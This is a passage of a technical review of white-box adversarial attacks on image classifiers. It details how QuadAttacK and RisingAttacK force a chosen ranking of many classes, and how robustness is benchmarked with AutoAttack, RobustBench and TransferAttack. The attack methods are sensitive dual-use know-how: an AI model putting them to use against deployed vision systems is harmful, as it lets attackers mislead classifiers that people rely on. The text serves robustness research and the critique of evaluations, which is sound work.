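The second loss, adversarial distillation, compares the network's output with a chosen probability for every class. To set these probabilities, the attacker gives the first target a logit of 10 and each later target 0.3 less than the one before. Every other class gets a low logit that depends on how similar its name is to the targets' names, as measured by word vectors. After the softmax, each target is about 1.35 times as probable as the next. The attacker then minimises the difference between the network's output and these probabilities, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The drawback is that the loss prescribes a probability for all 1,000 classes, although the attacker only wants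 to control the order of K of them.

Zhang and Wu tested lists of up to ten classes on three convolutional networks. In 2023, Paniagua and colleagues reran adversarial distillation with K = 10 and a single run of 60 steps. It succeeded for 10.0% of images on ResNet-50, 51.1% on DenseNet-121 (a convolutional network in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers), 5.3% on DeiT-S (a small vision transformer from a family designed to train on less data), and none on ViT-B.

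### QuadAttacK: solving for the features first

QuadAttacK drops the hand-made loss. It relies on the fact that the last layer of all these networks is linear. If f is the list of features that enters the last layer, the logits are

z = Wf + b

and a requirement such as z(t₁) > z(t₂) is a linear inequality in f. The attacker can therefore look for the features closest to the image's current features that would give the required ranking. Minimising a squared distance subject to linear inequalities is a quadratic program, a standard problem for which efficient solvers exist. Paniagua and colleagues required each margin to be at least 0.2 rather than just positive, to keep the solution off the boundary.

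The solution is a set of features, and the attacker still needs an image that produces them. QuadAttacK backpropagates the distance between the current and desired features, together with a penalty on the size of the perturbation, and takes one gradient step on the pixels. The new image has different features, so the attacker solves the quadratic program again before taking the next step.

With K = 10 and 60 steps, this raised the success rate from 10.0% to 99.8% on ResNet-50, from 51.1% to 99.6% on DenseNet-121, from 5.3% to 97.8% on DeiT-S and from zero to 84.8% on ViT-B. It was slower than adversarial distillation, running about 2.5 iterations a second on ResNet-50 compared with 32. Reaching the nearest suitable features may also require a large change to the pixels, since a short distance in feature space can require a long one in image space. This weakness matters more as K grows.

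### RisingAttacK: one iteration

The 2025 attack RisingAttacK works directly on the pixels. It uses sequential quadratic programming, which replaces a hard problem with a series of quadratic programs, each based on a linear approximation at the current image.

The linear approximation from the first section applies to all the logits together. If J is the Jacobian of the logits z at the current image, a further change δ to the image turns z into roughly z + Jδ. Each ranking requirement is then a linear inequality in δ. There are 999 inequalities in 150,528 unknowns, too many to solve quickly at every step.

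RisingAttacK first shortens the list of logits to 6K + 1 numbers, or 181 for K = 30. It keeps the logits of the K targets and of the 5K non-targets that currently rank highest, and replaces the rest with their average, weighted by softmax probability. This average is close to the largest of the replaced logits when that one is well above the others. The method then requires the whole shortened list to be in descending order. This is stricter than the attack's definition, because it also keeps the strongest non-targets in their current order, which the attacker does not need to control.

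Write g for the current margins between neighbours on the shortened list, and m for the smallest margin the attacker will accept. The linearised requirements are

Aδ ≤ g − m

where each row of A is the gradient of one margin with its sign reversed. Paniagua and colleagues call A the adversarial Jacobian. The left side is the amount by which δ lowers each margin, and the right side is the amount each margin can spare. In the earlier example, with logits of 8.0 for "bus", 6.5 for "ostrich" and 6.3 for "crane", suppose the attacker wants "ostrich" first and "crane" second. "Ostrich" leads "crane" by 0.2, and "crane" trails "bus" by 1.7. With m = 0, the perturbation may lower the first margin by at most 0.2 and must raise the second by at least 1.7. The step described earlier raised "crane" above "bus" but also above "ostrich", so it would have failed.

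The next operation is a singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a product of three:

A = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V, the right singular vectors, are patterns of pixel changes, each of length one and all perpendicular to each other. Adding one of these patterns to the image changes the margins in fixed proportions, which the matching column of U lists. The singular value, a number on the diagonal of Σ, gives the strength of the effect. For K = 30 there are at most 180 patterns with any effect. A change perpendicular to all of them leaves every linearised margin where it was, so it would add to the size of the perturbation and achieve nothing. The attacker can therefore restrict the search to

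δ = Vε

where ε holds one coefficient for each of the 180 patterns and V contains only those columns. Because the patterns are perpendicular and of length one, δ and ε have the same ℓ2 norm. What remains is a quadratic program with 180 unknowns:

minimise ‖ε‖², such that UΣε ≤ g − m

The solution tends to contain a few extreme pixel changes, which Paniagua and colleagues suspect come from pixels where the linear approximation is poor. They cap the absolute changes at their 99.5th percentile, which affects about 750 of the 150,528 values. They then reset any pixel value outside the valid range.

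The last element is the anchor, the image from which the quadratic program measures distance. If the anchor is the original image, the program looks for a small total perturbation, which is the attack's aim, but the attack may take many steps to reach the required ranking. If the anchor is the current perturbed image, the program looks for the smallest change to that image, and the attack reaches the ranking faster, usually with a larger total perturbation. RisingAttacK uses the original image as long as it has recently found a successful perturbation, and switches to the current image after a set number of steps without one.

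### A step that does not hold in general

The quadratic program above differs from the one Paniagua and colleagues print in one respect. They multiply both sides of the constraints by Uᵀ. The matrix U is orthogonal, so UᵀU is the identity and U disappears from the left side:

Σε ≤ Uᵀ(g − m)

When a list of inequalities must all hold, multiplying by an orthogonal matrix can change which solutions are allowed, because the matrix may reverse signs and mix the entries. This step would be correct for an equation.

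A single constraint shows the problem. Suppose "ostrich" trails "bus" by 1.5 and the attacker wants to close the gap, which requires Aδ ≤ −1.5. With one row, U is a single number, either 1 or −1. The choice is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of U and V together leaves their product unchanged, but it affects the result. If U is 1, the printed constraint is σε ≤ −1.5, and its smallest solution closes the gap as intended. If U is −1, the printed constraint is σε ≤ 1.5, and its smallest solution is ε = 0, which leaves the image unchanged and the gap open.

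The printed version is also suspiciously easy, since it needs no solver. Because Σ is diagonal, each coefficient has its own constraint. Its best value is zero if the right-hand entry is zero or positive, and otherwise that entry divided by the singular value. The actual ranking constraints interact, as the ninth, tenth and eleventh targets do, and usually have no such formula.

Leaving U on the left fixes the error and keeps the problem the same size, with 180 unknowns and 180 constraints. The error affects the derivation and the paper's suggestion that the ratio of the transformed right-hand entry to its singular value shows how easy each constraint is to satisfy. It doesn't cast doubt on the reported success rates, which count how often the network produced the required ranking.

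### Why the singular vectors do not explain the vulnerability

The title of the 2025 paper describes adversarial perturbations as combinations of the right singular vectors of the adversarial Jacobian. This is correct for a single linearised step. The right singular vectors with nonzero singular values span the same space as the rows of A, which are gradients of margins. The shortest solution stays within that space because a perpendicular change adds length without changing any margin.

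The simplest case was familiar long before 2025. Tursynbek and colleagues describe DeepFool, an earlier untargeted attack that treats the network as linear near the image. To close the gap to one other class, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation is

δ = (gap / ‖w‖²) · w

where w is the gradient of the other class's logit minus that of the true class. The perturbation lies along a single gradient difference. With 180 constraints it lies along a combination of up to 180 of them.

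Nothing in this argument depends on convolution, attention or training. It applies to any differentiable network, including one that resists attacks well. In such a network the shortest linearised solution would still be a combination of the singular vectors, but it would be long, because the singular values would be small compared with the gaps to close. What makes a network vulnerable is that modest pixel changes move its margins a long way, and the decomposition describes this sensitivity without giving a reason for it. Finding the same structure in ResNet-50 and ViT-B is therefore no evidence of a common cause. (Whether the singular vectors of one network also work on another is a separate question, which belongs with the geometric explanations.)

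The Jacobian changes from step to step, so the final perturbation combines different sets of singular vectors rather than one fixed set. Clipping extreme values can also move the result slightly out of their span.

### Four networks and 1,000 images

Paniagua and colleagues tested RisingAttacK on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ViT-B and DeiT-B, a larger relative of DeiT-S. They took 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one from each class, that all four networks classified correctly. They drew five random lists of 30 target classes and used the first K entries of each for K = 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. They used the same five lists for every image, replacing the image's own class wherever it appeared. Each attack started from a zero perturbation and ran for 30 or 60 steps with full access to the network.

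The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced the whole required ranking in 60 steps, averaged over the five lists. Each cell shows the result for RisingAttacK first, then QuadAttacK.

| K | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 93.9 / 100.0 | 97.9 / 100.0 |
| 5 | 95.6 / 99.7 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 57.1 / 99.8 | 99.9 / 99.8 |
| 10 | 99.4 / 98.7 | 100.0 / 99.9 | 99.4 / 91.3 | 100.0 / 97.6 |
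| 15 | 98.7 / 94.4 | 100.0 / 98.7 | 99.9 / 84.0 | 100.0 / 97.5 |
| 20 | 83.1 / 83.4 | 98.1 / 83.4 | 98.6 / 78.3 | 99.6 / 96.1 |
| 25 | 84.2 / 60.2 | 93.7 / 17.3 | 99.4 / 68.7 | 98.5 / 86.4 |
| 30 | 66.4 / 20.8 | 40.7 / 0.0 | 95.3 / 32.7 | 51.5 / 6.4 |

The attacks had no fixed budget, so the perturbation sizes need to be reported with the success rates. The paper seems to have swapped the headings of its ℓ1 and ℓ2 columns. For ResNet-50 at K = 30, it gives an ℓ1 norm of 7.0 and an ℓ2 norm of 2,082, but a perturbation's ℓ1 norm cannot be smaller than its ℓ2 norm. The 2023 QuadAttacK paper lists ℓ1 norms in the hundreds and thousands and ℓ2 norms in single digits, as expected.

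With the headings corrected, the average ℓ2 norm of RisingAttacK's successful perturbations grew from 0.6 at K = 1 to 7.0 at K = 30 on ResNet-50, and from 0.4 to 9.7 on ViT-B. The largest change to any pixel value averaged between 1.3/255 and 2.2/255 at K = 1, depending on the network, and between 13/255 and 27/255 at K = 30. Paniagua and colleagues call a perturbation visually imperceptible if this largest change is below 8/255. The averages stayed below that limit up to K = 20 on ResNet-50 and DeiT-B, K = 15 on ViT-B and K = 10 on DenseNet-121. The limit is a convention of the field, and they did not test it on human viewers.

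### Low rates that reveal little about the network

RisingAttacK's 57.1% success rate on ViT-B at K = 5 can't be explained by the model's resistance, because the attack fixed the top ten classes on the same model in 99.4% of cases. Each list of five targets is the beginning of a list of ten, so a perturbation that fixes the top ten also fixes the top five (apart from the occasional replaced target). Successful perturbations for five targets therefore existed in nearly every case, though the ones found at K = 10 were larger on average, and the attack missed many of them when it had the easier goal. Extra steps didn't help, since the rate was 59.8% after 30 steps and 57.1% after 60. QuadAttacK reached 99.8% on the same five-target task.

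At K = 30, success depends heavily on the number of steps. On ResNet-50, RisingAttacK succeeded in 0.2% of attacks after 30 steps and 66.4% after 60. On DenseNet-121, the rate rose from zero to 40.7%. The rates were still rising when the attack stopped, so they are better read as minimum estimates of what an attacker could achieve than as measures of how well the networks resist.

The choice of targets matters about as much. On DeiT-B at K = 30, at least one of the five lists succeeded for 98.6% of the images, but all five succeeded for only 3.4%. Paniagua and colleagues also targeted the 30 classes with the lowest logits for each image, starting from the lowest. Compared with random lists, the success rate rose from 40.7% to 85.2% on DenseNet-121 and from 51.5% to 98.5% on DeiT-B. On ResNet-50 it fell from 66.4% to 53.4%, which moved that network from the second easiest of the four to steer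 to the hardest. The increases contrast with Zhang and Wu's 2020 finding that targets far from the true class were harder to reach. Classes that all score low on the same photograph may have more in common than classes drawn at random, which could make them easier to raise together, but the experiments didn't test this.

The results at K = 1 depend on just five target classes: mask, crutch, Gila monster, neck brace and grey fox. Small differences between networks, such as 97.9% against 99.9%, could easily change if five other classes were used.

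An attack's success rate on the same architecture can vary widely between studies. With K = 20 and 60 steps, QuadAttacK succeeded on 25.5% of images on ResNet-50 in the 2023 paper and on 83.4% in the 2025 paper. The two studies took their pretrained weights from different software collections, and the attack settings may also have differed, since the later attack produced larger perturbations. The gap of 58 percentage points between the two papers is wider than the gap between any two architectures at K = 20 in the 2025 results. At K = 30, the 2025 results differ more between the two transformers, ViT-B and DeiT-B, than between DeiT-B and either convolutional network, so they do not support the claim that one family is easier to steer than the other.

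### The figure of merit

To compare attacks that differ in both success rate and perturbation size, Paniagua and colleagues combine the two in a single number, which they call the figure of merit. For attack 1 against attack 2 it is

(success rate of 1 / success rate of 2) × average over the three norms of (size for 2 / size for 1)

Values above 1 favour attack 1. Exchanging the ℓ1 and ℓ2 headings doesn't affect it, because the average treats all three norms alike.

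For ViT-B at K = 5 and 60 steps, RisingAttacK's success rate was 0.572 times QuadAttacK's. QuadAttacK's perturbations were larger by a factor of 3.13 in ℓ2, 3.86 in ℓ1 and 2.25 in ℓ∞, an average of 3.08. Multiplying 0.572 by 3.08 gives 1.76, which is above 1, so RisingAttacK was the better attack by this measure, although it failed on 43% of attempts and QuadAttacK failed on 0.2%.

That verdict is questionable for two reasons. First, the formula lets small perturbations make up for failures without limit. An attack that worked on one image in a hundred, with perturbations a hundredth of the size, would tie with an attack that always worked. Second, the sizes are averaged over successful attacks only, so an attack that succeeds mainly on easy images will have small perturbations partly for that reason. Paniagua and colleagues warn that norms are comparable only when success rates are similar,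 but the figure of merit combines norms and success rates even when the rates differ.

The ratio can also become very large when QuadAttacK almost never succeeds. For ViT-B at K = 20 and 30 steps, it is 1,611 because QuadAttacK succeeded in two of 5,000 attempts. For ResNet-50 at K = 30 and 30 steps, it is infinite because QuadAttacK never succeeded, although RisingAttacK succeeded in only 11 attempts.

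In the 28 separate comparisons at 60 steps, RisingAttacK had the higher success rate in 20, QuadAttacK in seven, and they tied in one. RisingAttacK's advantage was clearest from K = 25 upwards, and for K between 5 and 25 its successful perturbations were smaller on average in all three norms on every network. However, RisingAttacK does more computation per step. At K = 30 on ViT-B, it took 43 seconds per image and QuadAttacK took five, mostly because RisingAttacK computes gradients for 181 outputs at each step. QuadAttacK could have run about 500 steps in the same time, and its success rate had risen from zero after 30 steps to 32.7% after 60. The comparison therefore doesn't show which attack would succeed more often with equal computing time.

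### What the results say about a shared vulnerability

The experiments are strong evidence of a shared vulnerability. At K = 15, RisingAttacK fixed the complete ranking in at least 98.7% of attacks on each of the four networks, two of which are convolutional and two of which are vision transformers. The largest pixel change averaged between 6/255 and 9/255. The required rankings were arbitrary, and chance can't explain the success rate. An attacker with the weights of any of these networks can control far more of its output than the top class.

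Paniagua and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each network from that network's own gradients, so the same image and list of targets led to four different perturbations. The success rates in the table count each perturbation's effect only on the network it was computed for, so they don't show that a perturbation for one network works on another. QuadAttacK's perturbations do not transfer easily between networks, since the attack tailors them to the features of one model, and Paniagua and colleagues listed this as a limitation in their 2023 paper.

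The university's publicity went further than the experiments. NC State's press office wrote in *New Attack Can Make AI ‘See’ Whatever You Want* that RisingAttacK works on "all of the most widely used AI computer vision systems", and called the four networks tested the "four most commonly used vision AI programs". The paper describes its two convolutional networks as "representative" and explains that its choice of models follows the QuadAttacK study. Neither text gives any figures on use. Representative networks are a reasonable sample for testing whether an attack works on different designs, but a claim about the most widely used systems would need a survey of what people deploy. NC State also mentioned autonomous vehicles and X-ray machines, but the experiments covered four ImageNet classifiers, with an attacker who had each network's weights and could set every pixel value directly.

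## How vulnerability is measured and compared across architectures

A vulnerability score depends on the attack and the rules for counting successes as well as on the network, as RisingAttacK's uneven results on ViT-B showed. To compare a convolutional network with a vision transformer, a researcher has to apply the same rules to both and use an attack that works well on each.

### Which images and which errors count

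Papers on attacks usually report an attack success rate. Papers on defences usually report robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. For an untargeted attack, each measure follows from the other:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate on correctly classified images)

Clean accuracy is a network's accuracy on unperturbed images. If a network has a clean accuracy of 80% and an attacker overturns half of its correct predictions, its robust accuracy is 40%.

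Some studies count every wrong prediction on a perturbed image as a success, including mistakes the network would have made anyway. If an attack overturns half of a network's correct predictions, this method gives a success rate of 60%, instead of 50%, for a network with a clean accuracy of 80%, and 70% for one with a clean accuracy of 60%. The two networks are equally vulnerable on the images they classify correctly, but the less accurate one looks worse by both this success rate and robust accuracy. Paniagua and colleagues avoided this problem in their RisingAttacK tests by keeping only images that all four networks classified correctly, though such images are probably easier than average.

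Wang and colleagues define the success rate as the share of perturbed images whose predicted class differs from the true class. This definition fits only the untargeted half of their benchmark, because a targeted attack succeeds only when the predicted class is the target. The two measures give very different results for the adversarially trained network they attacked. Many untargeted attacks, including some of the weakest, scored close to 40% on it, which suggests that the network would have made most of those errors without any attack. All but one of the targeted attacks on it scored 0.3% or less.

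A targeted score also depends on how researchers choose the target classes. Wang and colleagues use the target label supplied with each image in their dataset. Other studies choose classes at random or take those with the highest or lowest logits. This choice can change which network appears hardest to attack, as it did for RisingAttacK with lists of 30 classes.

### Fixed budgets and smallest perturbations

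A success rate at a fixed budget and an average smallest perturbation can rank networks differently.

Which of two networks looks more vulnerable can depend on the perturbation budget. Suppose an attacker needs an ℓ∞ perturbation of 1/255 for half of the images on network A and 10/255 for the other half, but 4/255 for every image on network B. At a budget of 2/255, the attacker succeeds on half of the images on A and none on B, so A looks more vulnerable. At 8/255, the attacker succeeds on half of the images on A and all of them on B, so B looks more vulnerable. The average perturbation needed is 5.5/255 for A and 4/255 for B, which also makes B look more vulnerable. Plotting the success rate against the budget shows that the order changes at 4/255, which can't be seen from the average or from the success rate at a single budget.

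A large budget can also hide differences between networks. In RisingAttacK's successful single-target perturbations, the largest change to any pixel value averaged only 1.3/255 to 2.2/255 on its four undefended networks. A good white-box attack with a budget of 16/255 would succeed on nearly every image on all four, so its success rates could not be used to rank them.

Image size matters when comparing ℓ2 budgets. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, and a budget of 3 for ImageNet. Although the ImageNet budget is six times as large, either budget changes each value by only about 2/255 when spread evenly, because a 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many values.

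Preprocessing can change the perturbation budget without anyone noticing. Many networks take pixel values rescaled from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. If a program applies a limit of 8/255 after this rescaling, the attacker can change each original value by only 4/255. Shrinking an image also averages neighbouring pixels, which can cancel part of a perturbation. An attacker who perturbs the image after resizing avoids that loss, but a real system may not allow this.

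Saving a perturbed image can also alter the perturbation. Wang and colleagues point out that several studies test perturbed images as unrounded decimal values, whereas an attacker would normally have to save and send a file. Saving rounds each value to one of 256 levels, which shifts it by up to half a level. That shift is minor for a perturbation of 16 levels, but it can be half the size of a one-level perturbation. They recommend saving images as PNG or JPG files before testing them. The choice of format matters because JPG compression alters the rounded values again, while PNG preserves them exactly.

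### Hidden gradients and AutoAttack

An attack may fail because the attack itself is poor. Croce and Hein identified three weaknesses in the usual form of PGD. Its step size is fixed, and a bad choice can ruin the result. It also does not adjust to the number of iterations available or to whether the loss is improving. In their tests the loss often levelled off after a few iterations, so 1,000 steps of PGD were not necessarily a stronger attack than 100.

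The replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of twice the budget, which lets it explore widely. In a run of 100 iterations, it first checks its progress after 22 and then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size and restarts from the best perturbation so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check improved the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. The researcher only has to choose the number of iterations.

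Cross-entropy, the usual loss, can also fail. In a targeted attack, its gradient fades only after the attack has succeeded. In an untargeted attack, the gradient can be zero from the start and stop the attack, because the true class's probability may already round to exactly 1 on the clean image. A network can reach this state without being any harder to fool. In the school bus example, the logits are 8.0 for "bus", 6.5 for "ostrich" and 6.3 for "crane". Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the network's prediction for any image, but it raises the probability of "bus" from 0.71 to a number that a computer stores as 1.

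Croce and Hein found that PGD with cross-entropy was ineffective against one published defence because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no predictions, restored the gradient and sharply lowered the measured robust accuracy.

They therefore designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

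DLR = −(true class's logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

In the example, the loss is −1.5/1.7, or −0.88, and multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change it. The attacker increases the loss, which becomes positive once another class's logit exceeds the true class's. A targeted version replaces the highest logit among the other classes with the target's logit and adjusts the denominator.

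AutoAttack combines four attacks, all with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary, aimed at the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

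Under AutoAttack, a prediction counts as robust only if all four attacks fail to change it. Two of the attacks aim at particular classes, but any wrong class counts as a success, so AutoAttack tests the untargeted goal. Even for this goal, targeted attacks with the DLR loss were stronger than untargeted ones in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR and ImageNet classifiers.

The table gives the robust accuracy (%) of four CIFAR-10 classifiers under each attack, at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. Mądry et al. trained the first on perturbed images. The others are defences from Atzmon et al. (2019), Pang et al. (2020) and Xiao et al. (2020).

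| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

The three gradient-based attacks gave nearly the same accuracy for Mądry's classifier, as expected if its gradients are informative. Pang's classifier appeared almost perfectly robust when attacked with the cross-entropy loss alone, but the DLR loss reduced its accuracy to zero. Random search was more effective against Xiao's classifier than any gradient-based attack, a clear sign that its gradients were misleading.

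Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic classifiers from published defences. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. In the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had restarted PGD 180 times. Croce and Hein still recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test, because an attack designed for a particular defence may do better. In a 2019 checklist, Nicholas Carlini and others say that evaluating a new defence properly requires tailored attacks, varied attacks and a check that each has converged. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its variety of attacks, fixed settings and automatic convergence checks.

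### RobustBench

A comparison of two architectures is only as reliable as the weaker of the two evaluations. If an attack works well on a ResNet but is hindered by vanishing gradients on a ViT, the ViT will look more robust than it is. A standard test reduces this risk. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) provide one in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They run the test themselves instead of relying on the figures that a defence's designers submit.

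The leaderboard excludes classifiers whose input gradients are generally zero, whose output for the same image can vary, or that solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because these properties make standard attacks unreliable. Some excluded defences may be good, but Croce and colleagues preferred a narrower leaderboard to one with inflated scores.

Three columns matter most in a comparison. "Standard" accuracy is the accuracy on clean images. "AutoAttack robust accuracy" is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly under every one of the four attacks. Images it gets wrong without an attack count as errors. "Best known robust accuracy" is the lowest robust accuracy found in any evaluation. For the top CIFAR-10 entry in 2021, the AutoAttack figure was 66.58% and the best known figure was 66.56%.

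All robust accuracies of this kind are upper bounds. A better attack could only lower them, because one successful perturbation is enough to show that a prediction isn't robust. Certified methods instead prove a lower bound, which is usually much more pessimistic. Calculating the exact value is impractical for large networks.

For ImageNet, RobustBench uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, compared with 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The leaderboard also marks networks trained on extra data, since this raises both clean and robust accuracy. Without that label, a reader might attribute gains from a larger dataset to the architecture.

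RobustBench aims to track real progress in robustness, according to its website, so its entries are networks that someone has tried to make robust. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness but notes that it includes no ordinary networks as baselines. RobustBench can therefore help compare an adversarially trained ConvNeXt with an adversarially trained Swin, but it can't show which architecture is easier to steer towards a chosen class without that training.

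### The TransferAttack protocol

RobustBench assumes that the attacker has each network's weights. TransferAttack, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, instead tests whether perturbations computed on one network work on others. It covers more than 100 published attacks under common settings:

- Images: 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, each with a true label and a target label, resized from 299 × 299 to 224 × 224 pixels.
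- Budget: 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, with steps of 1.6/255.
- Iterations: 10 for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.
- Convolutional networks: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3.
- Transformers and hybrids: ViT, PiT (a transformer with pooling), Visformer (a mixture of convolution and attention) and Swin (a transformer that computes attention within small windows).
- Defences: an adversarially trained network, randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, and three methods that try to remove the perturbation before classification.

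By default the attacker computes perturbations on ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 results are therefore white-box results, and those for the other networks measure transfer.

This design tests attacks well, but it doesn't rank architectures by vulnerability. When ResNet-50 is the surrogate, the other convolutional networks are more similar to it than the transformers are, so a lower success rate on ViT may only mean that ViT responds differently from ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues also include attacks computed on ViT, but most of these are different attacks, designed for transformers. The two groups therefore differ in the attacks used as well as in the direction of transfer.

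The average success rate that Wang and colleagues report for each attack should also be read with care. It gives equal weight to all eight ordinary networks and all five defences, and it includes the surrogate, ResNet-50, although the benchmark is about transfer. The targeted attack SU averages 10.8%, but most of that comes from the white-box result on ResNet-50, where it succeeded on every image. Without ResNet-50, its average is 3.4%.

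### Unfair comparisons between attacks

Wang and colleagues tested attacks under the same settings and found that newer ones were often no better than older ones, although the papers introducing them had usually implied that they were. VMI-FGSM, from 2021, steadies each step by using gradients from several points near the current image. Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it in the benchmark had a lower average success rate. Among attacks that resize, shift or otherwise transform the image before computing the gradient, seven of the 15 listed after DEM, which averages gradients over several resized copies, scored below it.

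Wang and colleagues attribute such results to missing baselines. A new attack can look strong if it isn't compared with the best earlier one. Several papers on image transformations compared their attacks with gradient-based attacks, which generally transfer less well. An attacker can also use both techniques at once, so comparing the two groups is of little help in choosing between them. Wang and colleagues advise comparing attacks within a group first and then testing how well attacks from different groups combine.

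Unequal computation can also distort comparisons. An attack that averages gradients over 20 copies of the image at each step needs about 200 gradient calculations for ten iterations, while a simple attack needs ten. A paper on either attack would report "ten iterations". Wang and colleagues recommend reporting how much computation an attack uses. This would also help when comparing architectures, since an attack may need many more steps on one network than on another. The figure of merit that Paniagua and colleagues used for RisingAttacK does not include computing time.

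The name of an architecture doesn't identify the network that a researcher attacked, because the same architecture can have different trained weights. Torchvision, a widely used software library, offers more than one set for ResNet-50. The updated weights come from training with stronger data augmentation (more varied alterations of the training images). Wang and colleagues say that these weights are more robust and recommend using them. A researcher who compares a ResNet-50 with old weights to a ViT trained with a modern recipe could mistake the effect of the recipe for an effect of attention.

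### Success rate and visible distortion

A success rate at a fixed budget does not measure how altered the image looks. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) examined how the two are related in medical images. They attacked four convolutional networks and three transformers on four datasets (tissue samples, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays), using seven untargeted methods at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. They also tested each perturbation on the other networks of the same family, which gave 3,500 combinations in total.

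For each combination, they recorded the success rate and three measures of distortion: the ℓ2 norm, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), and the structural similarity index (SSIM). PSNR compares the largest possible pixel value with the typical size of the change. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and is designed to match human perception more closely.

The three distortion measures agreed strongly, with absolute correlations of at least 0.87. Success rate was almost unrelated to any of them. Its strongest correlation in either family was −0.17, with SSIM on the convolutional networks. Curl and colleagues conclude that success rate alone is an inadequate measure of risk and that studies should also report distortion.

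Curl and colleagues' advice is sound, but their correlations are weaker evidence than they look. For images of a fixed size, PSNR is a logarithm of the ℓ2 norm with the sign reversed, so the perfect rank correlation of −1 they found between the two follows from the definitions.

The lack of correlation with the success rate is more surprising. Every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 32/255, so a good attack should succeed at least as often at 32/255, and usually much more often unless it already succeeds almost every time. Yet the average success rate for transfer between convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% over that range. A possible reason is that Curl and colleagues used networks with ImageNet weights and did not train them further on the medical images. They also attacked the whole test set and counted every misclassified image as a success. A classifier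 that guesses among nine types of tissue is wrong 89% of the time without any attack, and more distortion can't raise that rate by much.

The same doubt applies to their comparison of architectures. The white-box success rate was at least 99.5% on the transformers for every dataset, while on the convolutional networks it ranged from 79.6% to 99.5%. Transfer was also more successful between transformers than between convolutional networks. These gaps could arise even with perturbations that were equally effective on both families if the networks made different numbers of errors on clean images.

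### Are transformers harder to fool?

Soon after vision transformers appeared, researchers compared their robustness with that of convolutional networks and reached different conclusions. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao et al., 2021) found transformers more robust under both white-box and transfer attacks, and linked the difference to their lower reliance on high-frequency patterns, the fine detail in an image. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood et al., 2021) found transformers no more robust to white-box attacks, but observed that perturbations did not transfer readily between the two families. A transformer could therefore look robust if the attacker had only a convolutional surrogate.

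In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Yutong Bai and colleagues challenged earlier studies for comparing networks of different sizes with different training recipes. When they matched these conditions and gave the convolutional network the transformer's recipe, it became as robust to adversarial perturbations as the transformer. The transformer kept an advantage on images unlike those in the training data, but that is a separate property that doesn't involve an attacker.

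The type of perturbation can also determine which architecture ranks as more vulnerable. *Patch-Fool*, by Yonggan Fu and colleagues (2022), is an attack designed against transformers that concentrates the changes on a single patch and uses the network's attention to make them more effective. Transformers were more vulnerable to it than convolutional networks, although they had seemed more robust to standard attacks, which spread small changes over the whole image. This ranking depended on how densely and strongly the attacker perturbed the patch.

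Later work compared adversarially trained networks on ImageNet, where both families are robust enough for a comparison at 4/255 to be informative. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained ViTs and ConvNeXts and varied small parts of the design. The stem, the first stage of the network, mattered most. A standard ViT starts by projecting each patch separately, and ConvNeXt's first layer also cuts the image into non-overlapping patches. Replacing this stage with a short series of ordinary convolutions made both kinds of network more robust to ℓ∞ attacks, with larger gains against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which they had not been trained to resist. The training scheme also had a significant effect. Since a ViT with a convolutional stem is partly convolutional, such results are hard to credit to one family.

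*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent scores for four adversarially trained networks on the same 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet validation images. The scores came from ARES, a project that benchmarks robust training, and Reznik and colleagues checked them independently. Every column except the parameter count is a percentage, and both attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The last column is calculated from the clean and AutoAttack accuracies.

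| Network | Family | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 100-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct predictions overturned by AutoAttack |
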